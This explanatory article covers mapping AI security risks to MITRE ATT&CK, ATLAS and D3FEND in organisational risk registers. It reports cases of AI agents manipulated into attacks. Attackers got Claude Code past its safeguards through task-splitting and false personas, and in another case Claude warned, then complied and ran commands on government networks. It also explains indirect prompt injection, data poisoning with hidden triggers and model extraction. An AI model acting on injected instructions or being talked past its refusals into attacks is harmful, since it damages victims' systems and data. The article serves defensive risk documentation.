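# Mapping AI security risks to MITRE ATT&amp;CK and D3FEND in risk registers

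## What ATT&amp;CK, D3FEND and a risk register are

A risk register lists what could go wrong for an organisation. For each risk, it records how likely it is, how much harm it would do, what the organisation will do about it and who is responsible. Many security teams label the attacks in their register with identifiers from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do to computer networks, and the defences with entries from its companion, MITRE D3FEND. MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation, maintains both. Organisations now have to record risks from AI in the same registers, and the catalogues fit some of those risks much better than others.

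### One entry, with and without a technique number

The usual American definition of a risk register is broad: "a repository of risk information including the data understood about risks over time". It comes from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, and also appears in *Risk Register*, a glossary page from NIST, the US standards agency. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, offer a template with twelve columns: identifier, description, category, priority, likelihood, impact, the exposure that follows from likelihood and impact, response type, response cost, response description, owner and current status. They want every risk description to cover a threat, an asset, a method and an impact, so "passwords" alone would not be enough.

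Here is a shortened entry for stolen staff passwords at an imaginary company:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | 14 |
| Description | An outside attacker logs in to the company network with an employee's stolen password and copies customer records |
| Likelihood | High |
| Impact | High |
| Response | Require a second proof of identity for all remote logins |
| Owner | Head of IT operations |
| Status | Open, rollout under way |
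| ATT&CK technique | T1078, Valid Accounts |

The last row is not in the NIST template, though Quinn and colleagues expect organisations to add and drop columns. The entry is usable without the ATT&CK number. The first benefit of including it is a common name. One department may write "credential theft" and another "account compromise", leaving whoever merges their registers to guess whether these are the same risk. Recording T1078 in both entries reduces the guesswork.

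The number also leads to a page of evidence. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017), last revised in May 2026, lists more than sixty examples of attackers and malicious programs using real credentials. One is FIN10, a criminal group that entered company networks through remote-access services that required only a password. That is close to what the imaginary company fears, and it supports the response in the table. But the same page recommends a second proof of identity on every type of account, including local and cloud accounts, while the company has planned it only for remote logins. It also gives advice on detection, such as looking for a user who signs in from two places too far apart to have travelled between them in the time. The head of IT operations would therefore have some reason to reopen entry 14.

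Choosing a number also requires a team to decide what the risk is. T1078 covers the *use* of a working account. The ways an attacker might get the password have their own numbers, such as T1566, Phishing, for tricking an employee by email. A team that chooses T1078 when it is mainly worried about the theft will find defences against the wrong step. T1078.002, Domain Accounts, is a subdivision of T1078 that fits many offices more closely. MITRE's page for it covers accounts under Active Directory, the Microsoft service many companies use to manage staff logins.

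Sixty-odd examples are good evidence that attackers like the method, but none of this gives the likelihood that someone will try it on this company next year, or that the attempt will succeed.

### How ATT&CK is built

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 for its own use. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes a research project, FMX, that gave researchers a heavily monitored part of MITRE's own corporate network to experiment in. One team imitated known attackers there while another tried to detect them from the data the machines recorded. The researchers assumed that the intruder was already inside the network. To measure how well detection worked, both teams needed a shared list of attacker behaviour, which became ATT&CK.

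The first public version of ATT&CK, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics and covered Windows networks. MITRE later added macOS, Linux and cloud services to this part of the catalogue, now called Enterprise, and built separate parts for mobile devices and industrial control systems. Version 20, dated 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in Enterprise alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

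MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines these terms with one running example. A *tactic* is the attacker's goal at some point in the attack, such as getting credentials. A *technique* is a way of reaching that goal, such as dumping credentials from the operating system. A *sub-technique* is a more specific version of a technique, such as reading credentials from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. Below these is the *procedure*, which is what one particular attacker did, such as using PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, to insert code into LSASS and scrape passwords from its memory.

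Procedures don't have their own IDs. MITRE lists them as examples on technique pages, and a single procedure often belongs on several. The PowerShell case involves running a script, injecting code into a process and dumping credentials. ATT&CK has an entry for each, so this one event maps to three IDs.

Each technique has a number, such as T1078, and sub-techniques add three digits, as in T1078.002. A sub-technique has exactly one parent technique, but a technique can serve several tactics. For example, an attacker can use a stolen account to get in, stay in or gain higher permissions. ATT&CK added sub-techniques in 2020. Before that, Strom and colleagues acknowledge, some techniques were very broad, others described a single narrow behaviour, and the catalogue had become hard to survey.

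MITRE displays all this as a matrix, with a column for each tactic and the techniques beneath it. These are MITRE's fifteen Enterprise tactics in the order of the columns:

| ID | Tactic | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| TA0043 | Reconnaissance | Information for planning the attack |
| TA0042 | Resource Development | Resources to attack with |
| TA0001 | Initial Access | A way into the network |
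| TA0002 | Execution | To run malicious code |
| TA0003 | Persistence | To keep the foothold |
| TA0004 | Privilege Escalation | Higher permissions |
| TA0005 | Stealth | To pass for normal activity |
| TA0112 | Defense Impairment | To break the defenders' security tools |
| TA0006 | Credential Access | Account names and passwords |
| TA0007 | Discovery | Knowledge of the victim's systems |
| TA0008 | Lateral Movement | To get from one system to others |
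| TA0009 | Collection | Data that serves the attacker's goal |
| TA0011 | Command and Control | To direct the systems already compromised |
| TA0010 | Exfiltration | To get the data out |
| TA0040 | Impact | To manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April announced that Defense Evasion had been split into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Older registers and some MITRE pages still use the old name.

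MITRE treats the tactics as unordered, although the table looks like a timeline, and warns that a single intrusion may not include them all because the attacker's goals change along the way. MITRE contrasts this with the Cyber Kill Chain, an older model from the arms company Lockheed Martin, which has ordered phases. For example, someone who gets in with a stolen password (Initial Access) might look around (Discovery), steal an administrator's password (Credential Access), move to a second server (Lateral Movement) and look around again there (Discovery). This sequence runs back and forth across the table's columns. Two register entries with the same technique numbers can therefore describe quite different attacks, so if the order of events matters to a risk, the register has to give it in words.

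The catalogue also lists groups and campaigns. A *group*, such as FIN10, is a named set of attackers whose activity security researchers follow over time. MITRE defines a *campaign* as a set of intrusions over a specific period with common targets and objectives, whether or not anyone knows who was behind them. Version 20 has 178 groups and 57 campaigns in Enterprise. Both link to the techniques the attackers used, so a bank can look up the groups that rob banks and see which methods recur. However, many groups use the same techniques, and Strom and colleagues advise against naming a culprit from the techniques alone.

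MITRE draws these entries mainly from published threat intelligence and incident reports. This is what it means by "grounded in real-world observations", the phrase it used to describe ATT&CK when announcing a new advisory council (MITRE, 2026). It also accepts published research on new techniques that resemble what attackers commonly do, reasoning that attackers soon adopt such methods. A technique's absence from ATT&CK is weak evidence that nobody uses it, because the entries rely mostly on public evidence. Victims who don't disclose attacks contribute nothing, and MITRE warns that even for a campaign in the catalogue, the listed techniques are only the subset that open reporting has revealed.

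By design, ATT&CK concentrates on outside attackers who break into networks and operate there, and it does not try to list every possible software flaw. It is also not a checklist, because Strom and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect defences against every technique, and administrators routinely use some of the techniques themselves, such as running a standard command to see a computer's network settings.

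### ATLAS and D3FEND

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its tactics and techniques are modelled on ATT&CK's, and MITRE intends people to use the two together. Its entries come from real attacks and, according to MITRE's fact sheet, from realistic demonstrations by AI red teams, which attack systems to test them. An ATLAS number therefore does not always mean that a real attacker has used the technique. Some entries have counterparts in ATT&CK. For example, both catalogues have a Valid Accounts technique, and MITRE defines the ATLAS version, AML.T0012, to include the keys that let software use an AI service.

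D3FEND is a list of defensive techniques and the parts of a computer system they act on, stored as a graph that connects them to attack techniques. MITRE released a beta in June 2021 and version 1.0 in January 2025, with funding from the National Security Agency and the US Department of Defense. Peter Kaloroumakis, the MITRE ontologist who works on D3FEND, describes it as a common language for what defenders already do every day (MITRE, 2025). D3FEND uses ATT&CK's technique numbers, so T1078 in entry 14 also has a D3FEND page.

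### Three kinds of AI security risk

People use "AI security risk" to mean that an attacker may use AI, that an attacker may target AI, or that an AI system may do damage without an attacker. An organisation can face all three through the same product, which is one reason registers don't distinguish between them.

Most of the recent cases involve an *AI agent*, which is a model that uses tools to take actions over several steps towards a goal. An ordinary chatbot answers a question with text, but an agent asked to repair a program will open the files, change them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. Its tools might be a web browser, a command line or a company's email system, and it can use them in any way its permissions allow.

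In September 2025 GTG-1002, an espionage group with likely links to China, attacked about thirty organisations, including technology firms, banks and government bodies. The group used Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, and got past its safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks and giving the agent false personas. The agent then searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data with little human involvement. Anthropic described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, and MITRE has since added it to ATT&CK.

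ATT&CK is the right catalogue here because the victims were ordinary networks. Human intruders also use most of the techniques that MITRE lists for the campaign, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and exploiting a public-facing application. MITRE lists T1078 too, because the agent tried the passwords it had harvested. So entry 14 in the imaginary register already covers some AI-enabled attacks, though you can't tell that from its number. A few ATT&CK entries do concern AI directly, including one for obtaining access to an AI model as a tool. MITRE added more in version 20, along with a second campaign in which an attacker used Claude against the Mexican government. Thomson Reuters, citing the security firm Gambit Security, reports that the victims were the tax authority and at least eight other institutions.

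The best-known attack on an AI system itself is *prompt injection*, which uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is processing as text, and cannot reliably distinguish between them. Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one message from a stranger includes a line telling the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the assistant does so, the attacker has stolen documents without a password or malicious software. This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker hid the instructions in content that the model would read. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types them to the model. Agents make the problem worse because they can act on the instructions, whereas a chatbot could only repeat them.

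ATLAS catalogues such attacks. A risk register entry may also need ATT&CK, since an attacker who takes over an agent can use it to break into the rest of the network. The GTG-1002 campaign involved both kinds of attack. The attackers got Claude past its safeguards, which was an attack on a model, and then used it to attack thirty organisations.

The remaining kind has no attacker. For example, an agent tidying a company's cloud storage might misjudge which files are out of date and delete the only copy of the customer database. Neither ATT&CK nor ATLAS describes this, because both are catalogues of what adversaries do. If a team filled the empty ATT&CK column with one of the data destruction techniques under the Impact tactic, the entry would wrongly imply an intruder. It would also lead its owner towards defences against intruders, when the problem is the agent's own permissions.

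The risk still belongs in the register, because an entry doesn't require an attacker. Quinn and colleagues give a sample scenario in which a construction crew cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable and takes a company's financial systems offline.

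## Recording attackers' use of AI in ATT&CK

An attacker who gets a chatbot to write ransomware is using a technique that ATT&CK already lists, Malware Development (T1587.001). The technique is the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. Anyone recording the attack therefore has to decide whether to treat the use of AI as a separate technique with its own number or as a detail of the procedure, the particular way this attacker carried out an existing technique.

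### A separate number or a detail

Suppose the company from entry 14 expects attackers to give stolen passwords to an AI agent, which will try them on every system it can reach. If the company treats the AI as a detail of the attack, it keeps T1078 (Valid Accounts) in the entry and adds a sentence about the agent to the description. The defenses linked to T1078 still apply, because multi-factor authentication blocks a stolen password whether a person or an agent enters it. The company can also still compare this year's T1078 entries with last year's.

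An attacker's use of AI is hard to find later if it is recorded only in a risk's description. People sort and count register entries by technique number and colour in the techniques on a copy of the matrix, none of which takes the description into account. If the board asks which risks involve attackers using AI, someone has to read every entry.

A separate number solves this, but it creates a worse problem if it replaces the ordinary one. The same behaviour would then be recorded under two numbers, depending on whether anybody noticed the AI, and victims often can't tell. Investigators believe a language model wrote LazyWiper, one of MITRE's example programs, because the comments in its code make no sense. With sensible comments, it might have passed for human work. The AI number also leads to little useful advice. On its page for the sub-technique about obtaining AI tools, MITRE warns that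 preventive controls can't easily stop the activity because it happens outside the victim's systems.

Accounts of recent attacks support keeping the ordinary ATT&CK number. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that alerts from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its counterparts in Switzerland, Italy and Germany all describe familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. The industrial security firm Dragos came to a similar view after an AI-assisted break-in at a Mexican water utility. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the models produced no new ways of attacking industrial equipment but greatly sped up the use of public hacking methods. The attackers built and refined their tools almost in real time, including a 17,000-line program for harvesting credentials and moving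 between machines, but failed to get into the systems that run the plant.

An attacker's speed matters in a risk register even when the technique stays the same. T1078 (Valid Accounts) covers both an intruder who needs three weeks and one who needs an afternoon, but a company that reviews its login records every Monday has a reasonable defence against the first and almost none against the second.

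A separate column for AI use avoids most of the trade-off. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks, has two scales that a register could borrow. One records whether the AI assisted a human, worked semi-autonomously or ran the attack on its own. The other rates the evidence of AI use as confirmed, strong or suspected. Entry 14 could then keep T1078 in its technique column and have "semi-autonomous, confirmed" beside it. The evidence rating would refer to a real case behind the scenario, such as GTG-1002, where Anthropic observed an agent trying harvested passwords.

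### The entries that name AI

MITRE mostly treats AI as a detail, but it has given a few activities their own entries. Three of them matter for a register:

| ID | Name | What it covers | Does the number alone show AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1588.007 | Artificial Intelligence | Getting access to an AI tool | Yes |
| T1682 | Query Public AI Services | Asking a public AI service about possible targets | Yes |
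| T1683 | Generate Content | Producing text, audio, images or video for an operation | No |

T1588.007, the oldest ATT&CK entry for attackers' use of AI, belongs to Obtain Capabilities, a technique under the Resource Development tactic. The same technique has sub-techniques for obtaining malware and exploits. An attacker's use of a chatbot to write malware can therefore be recorded under two IDs, T1587.001 for the malware and T1588.007 for the chatbot.

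The definition of T1588.007 covers obtaining a tool, but some of MITRE's examples describe what attackers later did with it. APT28, a Russian espionage group, has used a program called LAMEHUG that queries a language model for commands to run on a machine the group has already broken into. These queries happen during an intrusion, whereas T1588.007 covers preparation. In its detection advice for T1588.007, MITRE assumes that most of the activity is invisible to the victim, but a request from an infected office computer to an AI service crosses the victim's own network. A team worried about programs like LAMEHUG should add T1059, Command and Scripting Interpreter, to cover the commands the model returns.

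MITRE added the other two entries in version 19, in April 2026. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) covers attackers who use a language model to research targets. They might ask it to identify suitable people, find out which technology a company uses or find contact details for phishing. Kimsuky, a North Korean group, used language models to identify think tanks, government bodies and experts worth targeting. APT42, an Iranian group, used them to look for official email addresses and research potential business partners. MITRE lists the entry under Reconnaissance and distinguishes it from searching websites directly, which is a separate technique.

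Technique T1683, MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026), covers material for deception, such as a fake persona or a phishing email, whether attackers make it themselves, buy it or produce it with AI. It therefore applies even when no AI is used, as when an attacker forges an image with ordinary photo-editing software. The technique has two sub-techniques, Written Content (T1683.001) and Audio-Visual Content (T1683.002). MITRE's examples of the first include fabricated job advertisements and fraudulent financial messages, and the second includes synthetic voices and video altered during a live call. The definition excludes malicious code, which stays under Develop Capabilities, the parent of Malware Development.

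A company worried about a phone call that uses a cloned voice of its finance director would therefore list T1683.002 for the fake audio and another technique for the call. To show that the attack uses AI, it would have to add T1588.007 or use a separate column. T1683 doesn't yet help the company find a defence either, because MITRE's *Generate Content* page in D3FEND doesn't link the technique to any part of a computer system that a defence could act on.

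MITRE announced further "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques for Enterprise in version 20. They can only be a small part of the catalogue, since Enterprise has grown by just five techniques and four sub-techniques since MITRE's April release. Nearly everything an attacker can do with AI is still recorded as an ordinary technique with a note.

### The breach of Mexican government systems

MITRE added the Mexican campaign in version 20. Most of the public account of it comes from Gambit Security, whose staff came across the attacker's long conversations with Claude in publicly accessible material. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* summarises Gambit's full report of April 2026. A single attacker worked from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and stole hundreds of millions of citizens' records.

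The attacker told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker. According to a press account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude initially warned about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. When Claude got stuck, the attacker turned to ChatGPT. heise online's *Claude* reports that Gambit found questions there about how to move between machines, which credentials particular systems required and how likely the victims were to notice.

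Gambit and OpenAI disagree about how much ChatGPT helped. OpenAI told reporters that its tools had refused and that it had banned the accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit's later report describes extensive use of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the operation. In a risk register, this disagreement affects the evidence grade for ChatGPT but not which techniques are recorded.

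MITRE has recorded a similar case, GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that also used Claude Code. Its entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, lists 26 techniques, each with a short note on what the attackers did. Claude Code appears in 23 of the notes. According to the note for Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), for example, the attackers used Claude Code to send a custom exploit. The other three notes cover obtaining ordinary hacking tools, running the servers that hosted them and logging in with harvested credentials.

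If someone copies only the technique numbers into a register, almost all of this information is lost. Of the 26 techniques, only T1588.007 shows by itself that AI was used. The list also includes T1683 because Claude Code wrote up the attack's progress, but the same number could apply to a human taking notes.

The reported steps of the Mexican breach map to ATT&CK in much the same way. The assignments below are illustrative and follow MITRE's practice for GTG-1002, but they are not MITRE's own list for the Mexican campaign.

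| Reported step | Closest ATT&CK entry | Does the number show AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access to Claude and ChatGPT | T1588.007, Artificial Intelligence | Yes |
| Asking Claude which other systems to target | T1682, Query Public AI Services | Yes |
| Looking for weaknesses in government networks | T1595.002, Vulnerability Scanning | No |
| Writing scripts to exploit them | T1587.004, Exploits | No |
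| Running commands on government networks | T1059, Command and Scripting Interpreter | No |
| Automating the theft of data | T1020, Automated Exfiltration | No |
| Forging tax certificates | T1683.001, Written Content | No |

The second row comes from VentureBeat, which reports that the attacker kept asking Claude where else to find government identities and what else to attack. T1682 fits this only loosely, because MITRE wrote it for research before an intrusion and this attacker was already inside. The questions to ChatGPT about moving between machines fit even less well, because they weren't research into a target. They are best recorded in a note under whichever lateral movement technique the attacker then used. The word "Automated" in T1020 doesn't imply AI, since a short script that uploads files every night would also count.

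The forged certificates drew on live government data. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* reports that they looked genuine in manual checks although their digital signature was invalid. It also reports the researchers' view that many of the weaknesses the attacker exploited were preventable: unpatched systems, poorly managed credentials and networks without enough internal barriers. Those weaknesses belong with the ordinary techniques in the table. A register that recorded this risk only as T1588.007 and T1682 would make the use of AI easy to find but omit nearly everything the Mexican agencies could have fixed.

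### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

The most detailed evidence of how attackers usually use AI comes from Anthropic, which can see what its users ask for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account did, extracted the attack behaviour from the summary and mapped it to version 18 of ATT&CK, then the current version.

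The result was 13,873 observations covering 482 different techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in version 18. About 99% came from the Enterprise part of the catalogue and the rest from Mobile. There were about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques. Each observation therefore seems to represent roughly one account's use of one technique, however many times it used it, rather than a single attack.

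These are the most common techniques, with lateral movement added for comparison:

| Activity | ID in version 18 | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Malware Development | T1587.001 | 67.3% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information | T1027 | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System | T1005 | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses | T1562 | 54.9% |
| Lateral Movement (a whole tactic) | TA0008 | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help making malicious programs and hiding them. Defense Evasion, the tactic that version 19 later split, appeared in 84.4% of accounts. Far fewer used Claude for work inside a victim's network. Only 54 accounts used it to move between machines, and fewer than twelve did so through remote services such as SSH, a standard way to control another computer. Attacks on cloud infrastructure and Active Directory were also less common than their role in real intrusions would suggest.

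Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the actor, the model's contribution and the impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. What people asked for changed less, with account discovery, where an intruder looks for the accounts on a system, rising by 8.9% and phishing falling by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) interprets this as a shift from breaking into systems towards working inside them.

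The number of techniques an actor used was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was r = 0.27, which means it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts had more than 30. The number of techniques also varied little with skill, averaging about 16 for the least skilled actors and about 20 for the most skilled. Whether people used Claude through the chat window, the programming agent or the API did not affect the number either.

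On these figures, ranking AI-enabled attackers by the number of techniques listed for them would be close to worthless, at least as a substitute for Anthropic's score.

The type of technique was associated with a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. I find this less impressive because the score itself depends on the techniques.

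Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells have the highest risk weight in their scoring, so the weights may explain part of the difference.

### How far the figures reach

Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no record with any provider, and one who uses several services leaves part of a record with each. In the Mexican breach, the attacker put the questions about lateral movement to ChatGPT, so a mapping of the Claude account alone could have missed them. The 6.5% is therefore the share of accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, and the share of attackers who used any AI model for it could well be higher.

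Guru and colleagues also chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of bans, keeping the cases with enough detail to map. This probably favours people who used Claude a lot and for many things. Someone banned after one request for a phishing email would have left little to map. The median of 16 techniques may therefore be well above the median for all banned accounts.

Many of the observations are of requests, which may not lead to an attack. A person who had Claude write malware counts under T1587.001 even if the program never ran on anyone's computer. The scoring explicitly allows for this, giving the example of a user who develops working malware but has no known victim. So the 67.3% figure measures what people sought help with and can't be converted into a share of breaches.

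The rise from 33% to 56% has at least two possible causes. Attackers may have put Claude to more dangerous uses, or Anthropic may have become better at catching those who did. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. Of every 100 accounts in the first half of the year, 33 were medium risk or higher and 67 were low risk. If attackers' behaviour stayed the same and Anthropic improved only at finding the riskier accounts, it would have to catch about 85 of them instead of 33 for the share to reach 56%, roughly two and a half times as many in under a year. Better detection could plausibly explain part of the rise, but it would have to have improved a great deal to explain all of it.

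The study has no comparison group of attackers who worked without AI. Guru and colleagues suggest that 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago, but they have no matching set of accounts or attackers from that time, so the data can't show how much of the breadth came from AI. Attackers also wrote malware long before they had language models, and 67.3% may be higher or lower than the share who would have done so without AI.

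The accounts also end in March 2026. In October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave advice on intrusions by attackers who use ARTEX and similar agent systems built to test a network's security. If such tools have spread since the spring, the low figures for work inside a network are the most likely to be out of date.

### Verizon's report and the public count

Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study that many security teams use to estimate likelihoods, is a weak check on Anthropic's results about attackers' use of AI. Guru and colleagues supplied eleven months of their account data for the 2026 edition and added a twelfth month for their own publication. Where Verizon's findings on AI draw on those accounts, the two publications use overlapping data, so citing both in a register entry does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

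The public incident list is a better check because it starts from attacks instead of accounts. By 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* had 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which the attacker's use of AI was stated or credibly suspected:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI semi-autonomous or on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

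The share of listed operations in which AI carried out some of the attack with a degree of autonomy rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. This fits Anthropic's finding that people were moving from preparation to live operations, although the two are based on different measures. Each entry on the list is one operation, which may involve several accounts, and some entries are voice-cloning frauds that have little in common with network intrusions.

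The two also overlap. A model provider's own statement, backed by its records, is enough for the "confirmed" grade, so the list also includes attacks disclosed by companies like Anthropic. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers. The list's maintainers warn that they count only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, and interest in AI attacks has grown along with the attacks.

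ATT&CK also depends on public reports, and the gap is much wider there. In version 19, MITRE's page for T1588.007 had five examples of attackers obtaining AI tools. Each of Anthropic's 832 accounts would have qualified as an example. A team that estimated likelihood from the number of examples would be wrong by orders of magnitude.

The most useful result for entry 14 in Anthropic's study concerns Local Accounts (T1078.003), the part of Valid Accounts that covers logins stored on a single machine. This technique was three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than in the group as a whole. An agent can try harvested passwords on every machine it finds, which is a good reason to extend the planned second proof of identity to local accounts as well as remote logins.

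## Recording attacks on AI systems in ATLAS and ATT&CK

Suppose the company from entry 14 adds entry 15, in which a stranger's email makes the staff email assistant forward invoices to an outside address. Nobody steals a password or runs malicious software, so the ordinary technique numbers that cover most AI-enabled attacks are of little use. Until October 2026, ATT&CK had no technique for the central step, so a team had to take the number from ATLAS. Both catalogues now have one, so a register can easily count the same attack twice.

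### What the ATLAS data file contains

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a website and a machine-readable data file. Version 2026.07 of the file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. Fourteen link to the matching ATT&CK tactic, and two exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access (AML.TA0000) covers gaining access to a model, from full knowledge of its internals to using a product that contains it. AI Attack Staging (AML.TA0001) covers preparing an attack on that model, for example by training a substitute model to practise on. Attackers can do some of this preparation on their own computers, where the victim cannot interfere.

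Tactics with the same name can mean different things in ATLAS and ATT&CK. Defense Evasion in ATLAS means avoiding security software that uses AI, such as a malware detector, whereas ATT&CK's old tactic of that name covered hiding from any defence. The ATLAS tactic still links to TA0005, which ATT&CK has called Stealth since April and which has a wider scope than the ATLAS tactic.

ATLAS techniques have the prefix AML, short for adversarial machine learning, and otherwise follow ATT&CK's numbering. Each record in the file also has a maturity grade and, for some techniques, a link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. These six entries show how both fields behave:

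| ATLAS entry | ID | Linked ATT&CK technique | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Open Technical Databases | AML.T0000 | T1596 | Demonstrated |
| Journals and Conference Proceedings | AML.T0000.000 | None | Feasible |
| Pre-Print Repositories | AML.T0000.001 | T1596 | Demonstrated |
| Technical Blogs | AML.T0000.002 | T1596 | Feasible |
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts | AML.T0002 | None | Realized |
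| Datasets | AML.T0002.000 | None | Demonstrated |

*Feasible* means that researchers have shown that the technique works. *Demonstrated* means that a red team or a similar exercise has used it against a realistic system, and *realized* means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. A register that copies only the technique's number omits this grade. The team also has to copy the grade of the exact entry it uses. For example, acquiring public AI artifacts is graded *realized*, but the sub-technique for datasets is only *demonstrated*. Even *realized* is a poor guide to likelihood, since it requires only one incident.

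The link field has gaps. Journals and Conference Proceedings has no link, although its parent and both siblings do, and nothing in its definition explains the difference. So an empty field is weak evidence that ATT&CK has no counterpart. Converting in the other direction loses detail, because three of the entries above link to T1596.

A separate field gives the kind of system a technique applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or the ordinary enterprise network. A team that filters on "agentic AI" to find attacks specific to agents will also get techniques that apply to other kinds of AI, such as Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which has all three AI labels.

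The catalogue also contains case studies and mitigations, which are recommended defences linked to techniques. A case study breaks an attack into steps and gives each step a tactic and a technique. MITRE labels a case study an *incident* if a real attacker was involved and an *exercise* otherwise.

### How fast ATLAS is growing

The training organisation EC-Council counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations in ATLAS. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for November 2025. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques and the 84 probably doesn't, so the difference probably overstates how much the catalogue grew in the year or so between the two counts.

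Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 to expand ATLAS, provides a better measure of growth. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks, contributed to the phase that ended in April 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the project with helping to produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project also added a website filter for the maturity grades and moved ATLAS to monthly releases. ATT&CK's recent releases came out in April and October, so people who maintain a register that uses both catalogues have two different update schedules to follow.

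Much of the growth in ATLAS concerns AI agents. MITRE lists 15 new entries in its October 2025 release, made with the security company Zenity, while Vectra AI counts 14 techniques focused on agents. Several cover discovering an agent's configuration, such as its knowledge, its tools and the events that activate it. Others cover taking credentials from that configuration and using the agent's tools to collect or exfiltrate data. MITRE added Lateral Movement to ATLAS as a tactic in the same month, noting that agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. According to Zenity, the first update of 2026 also responded to agents that act across tools, identities and memory.

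A register entry written before October 2025 about an agent probably cites a broader technique ID than it needs. If it lists only "prompt injection", the owner should check whether one of the newer techniques describes what the attacker would do next.

### Four attacks on AI systems

Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) covers changing the examples or labels from which a model learns. Suppose the company's spam filter retrains every week on the messages that staff mark as safe. An attacker who controls a few staff mailboxes can keep marking fake invoices as safe until the filter lets them through. In a subtler version, the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears, so the usual accuracy tests won't find the problem. The tampering may be months old by the time it does damage, so recent login records may not show it. Defenders need to know where each batch of training data came from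 and keep an older model they can restore. If the attacker also broke into a database to alter the data, the alteration falls under Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) in ATT&CK.

An attacker can steal a model in two ways. The first is to break into a server and copy the file that holds the model's parameters, which is ordinary data theft and has ordinary ATT&CK numbers. The second is to ask the model a very large number of questions and train a new model on the answers. ATLAS calls this Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002), and the ATLAS number is necessary here because each question looks like ordinary use of the service. One defence is a quota on requests from a single source, which OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends as a protection against excessive use in general. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026)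 lists model cloning among the harms that OWASP associates with such use. A quota is less effective against an attacker with many accounts. A company that rents a model can usually leave this risk to the provider.

LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) has three sub-techniques: Direct (AML.T0051.000), Indirect (AML.T0051.001) and Triggered (AML.T0051.002). MITRE added Triggered in October 2025 for injections that a user's action or a system event sets off. MITRE notes that the attacker may hide the instructions from the user in an indirect injection. Entry 15 is indirect, and Triggered also fits if the email assistant summarises every message as it arrives.

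MITRE says the effects of an injection can last for the whole session, so an employee who asks the assistant about a malicious message and then about the payroll may get a manipulated answer to the second question. Coker reports OWASP's advice to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's own defences, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. For entry 15, that could mean letting the assistant read mail but not forward it outside the company. D3FEND won't help with this yet, because its pages for these ATLAS techniques have no links to defences.

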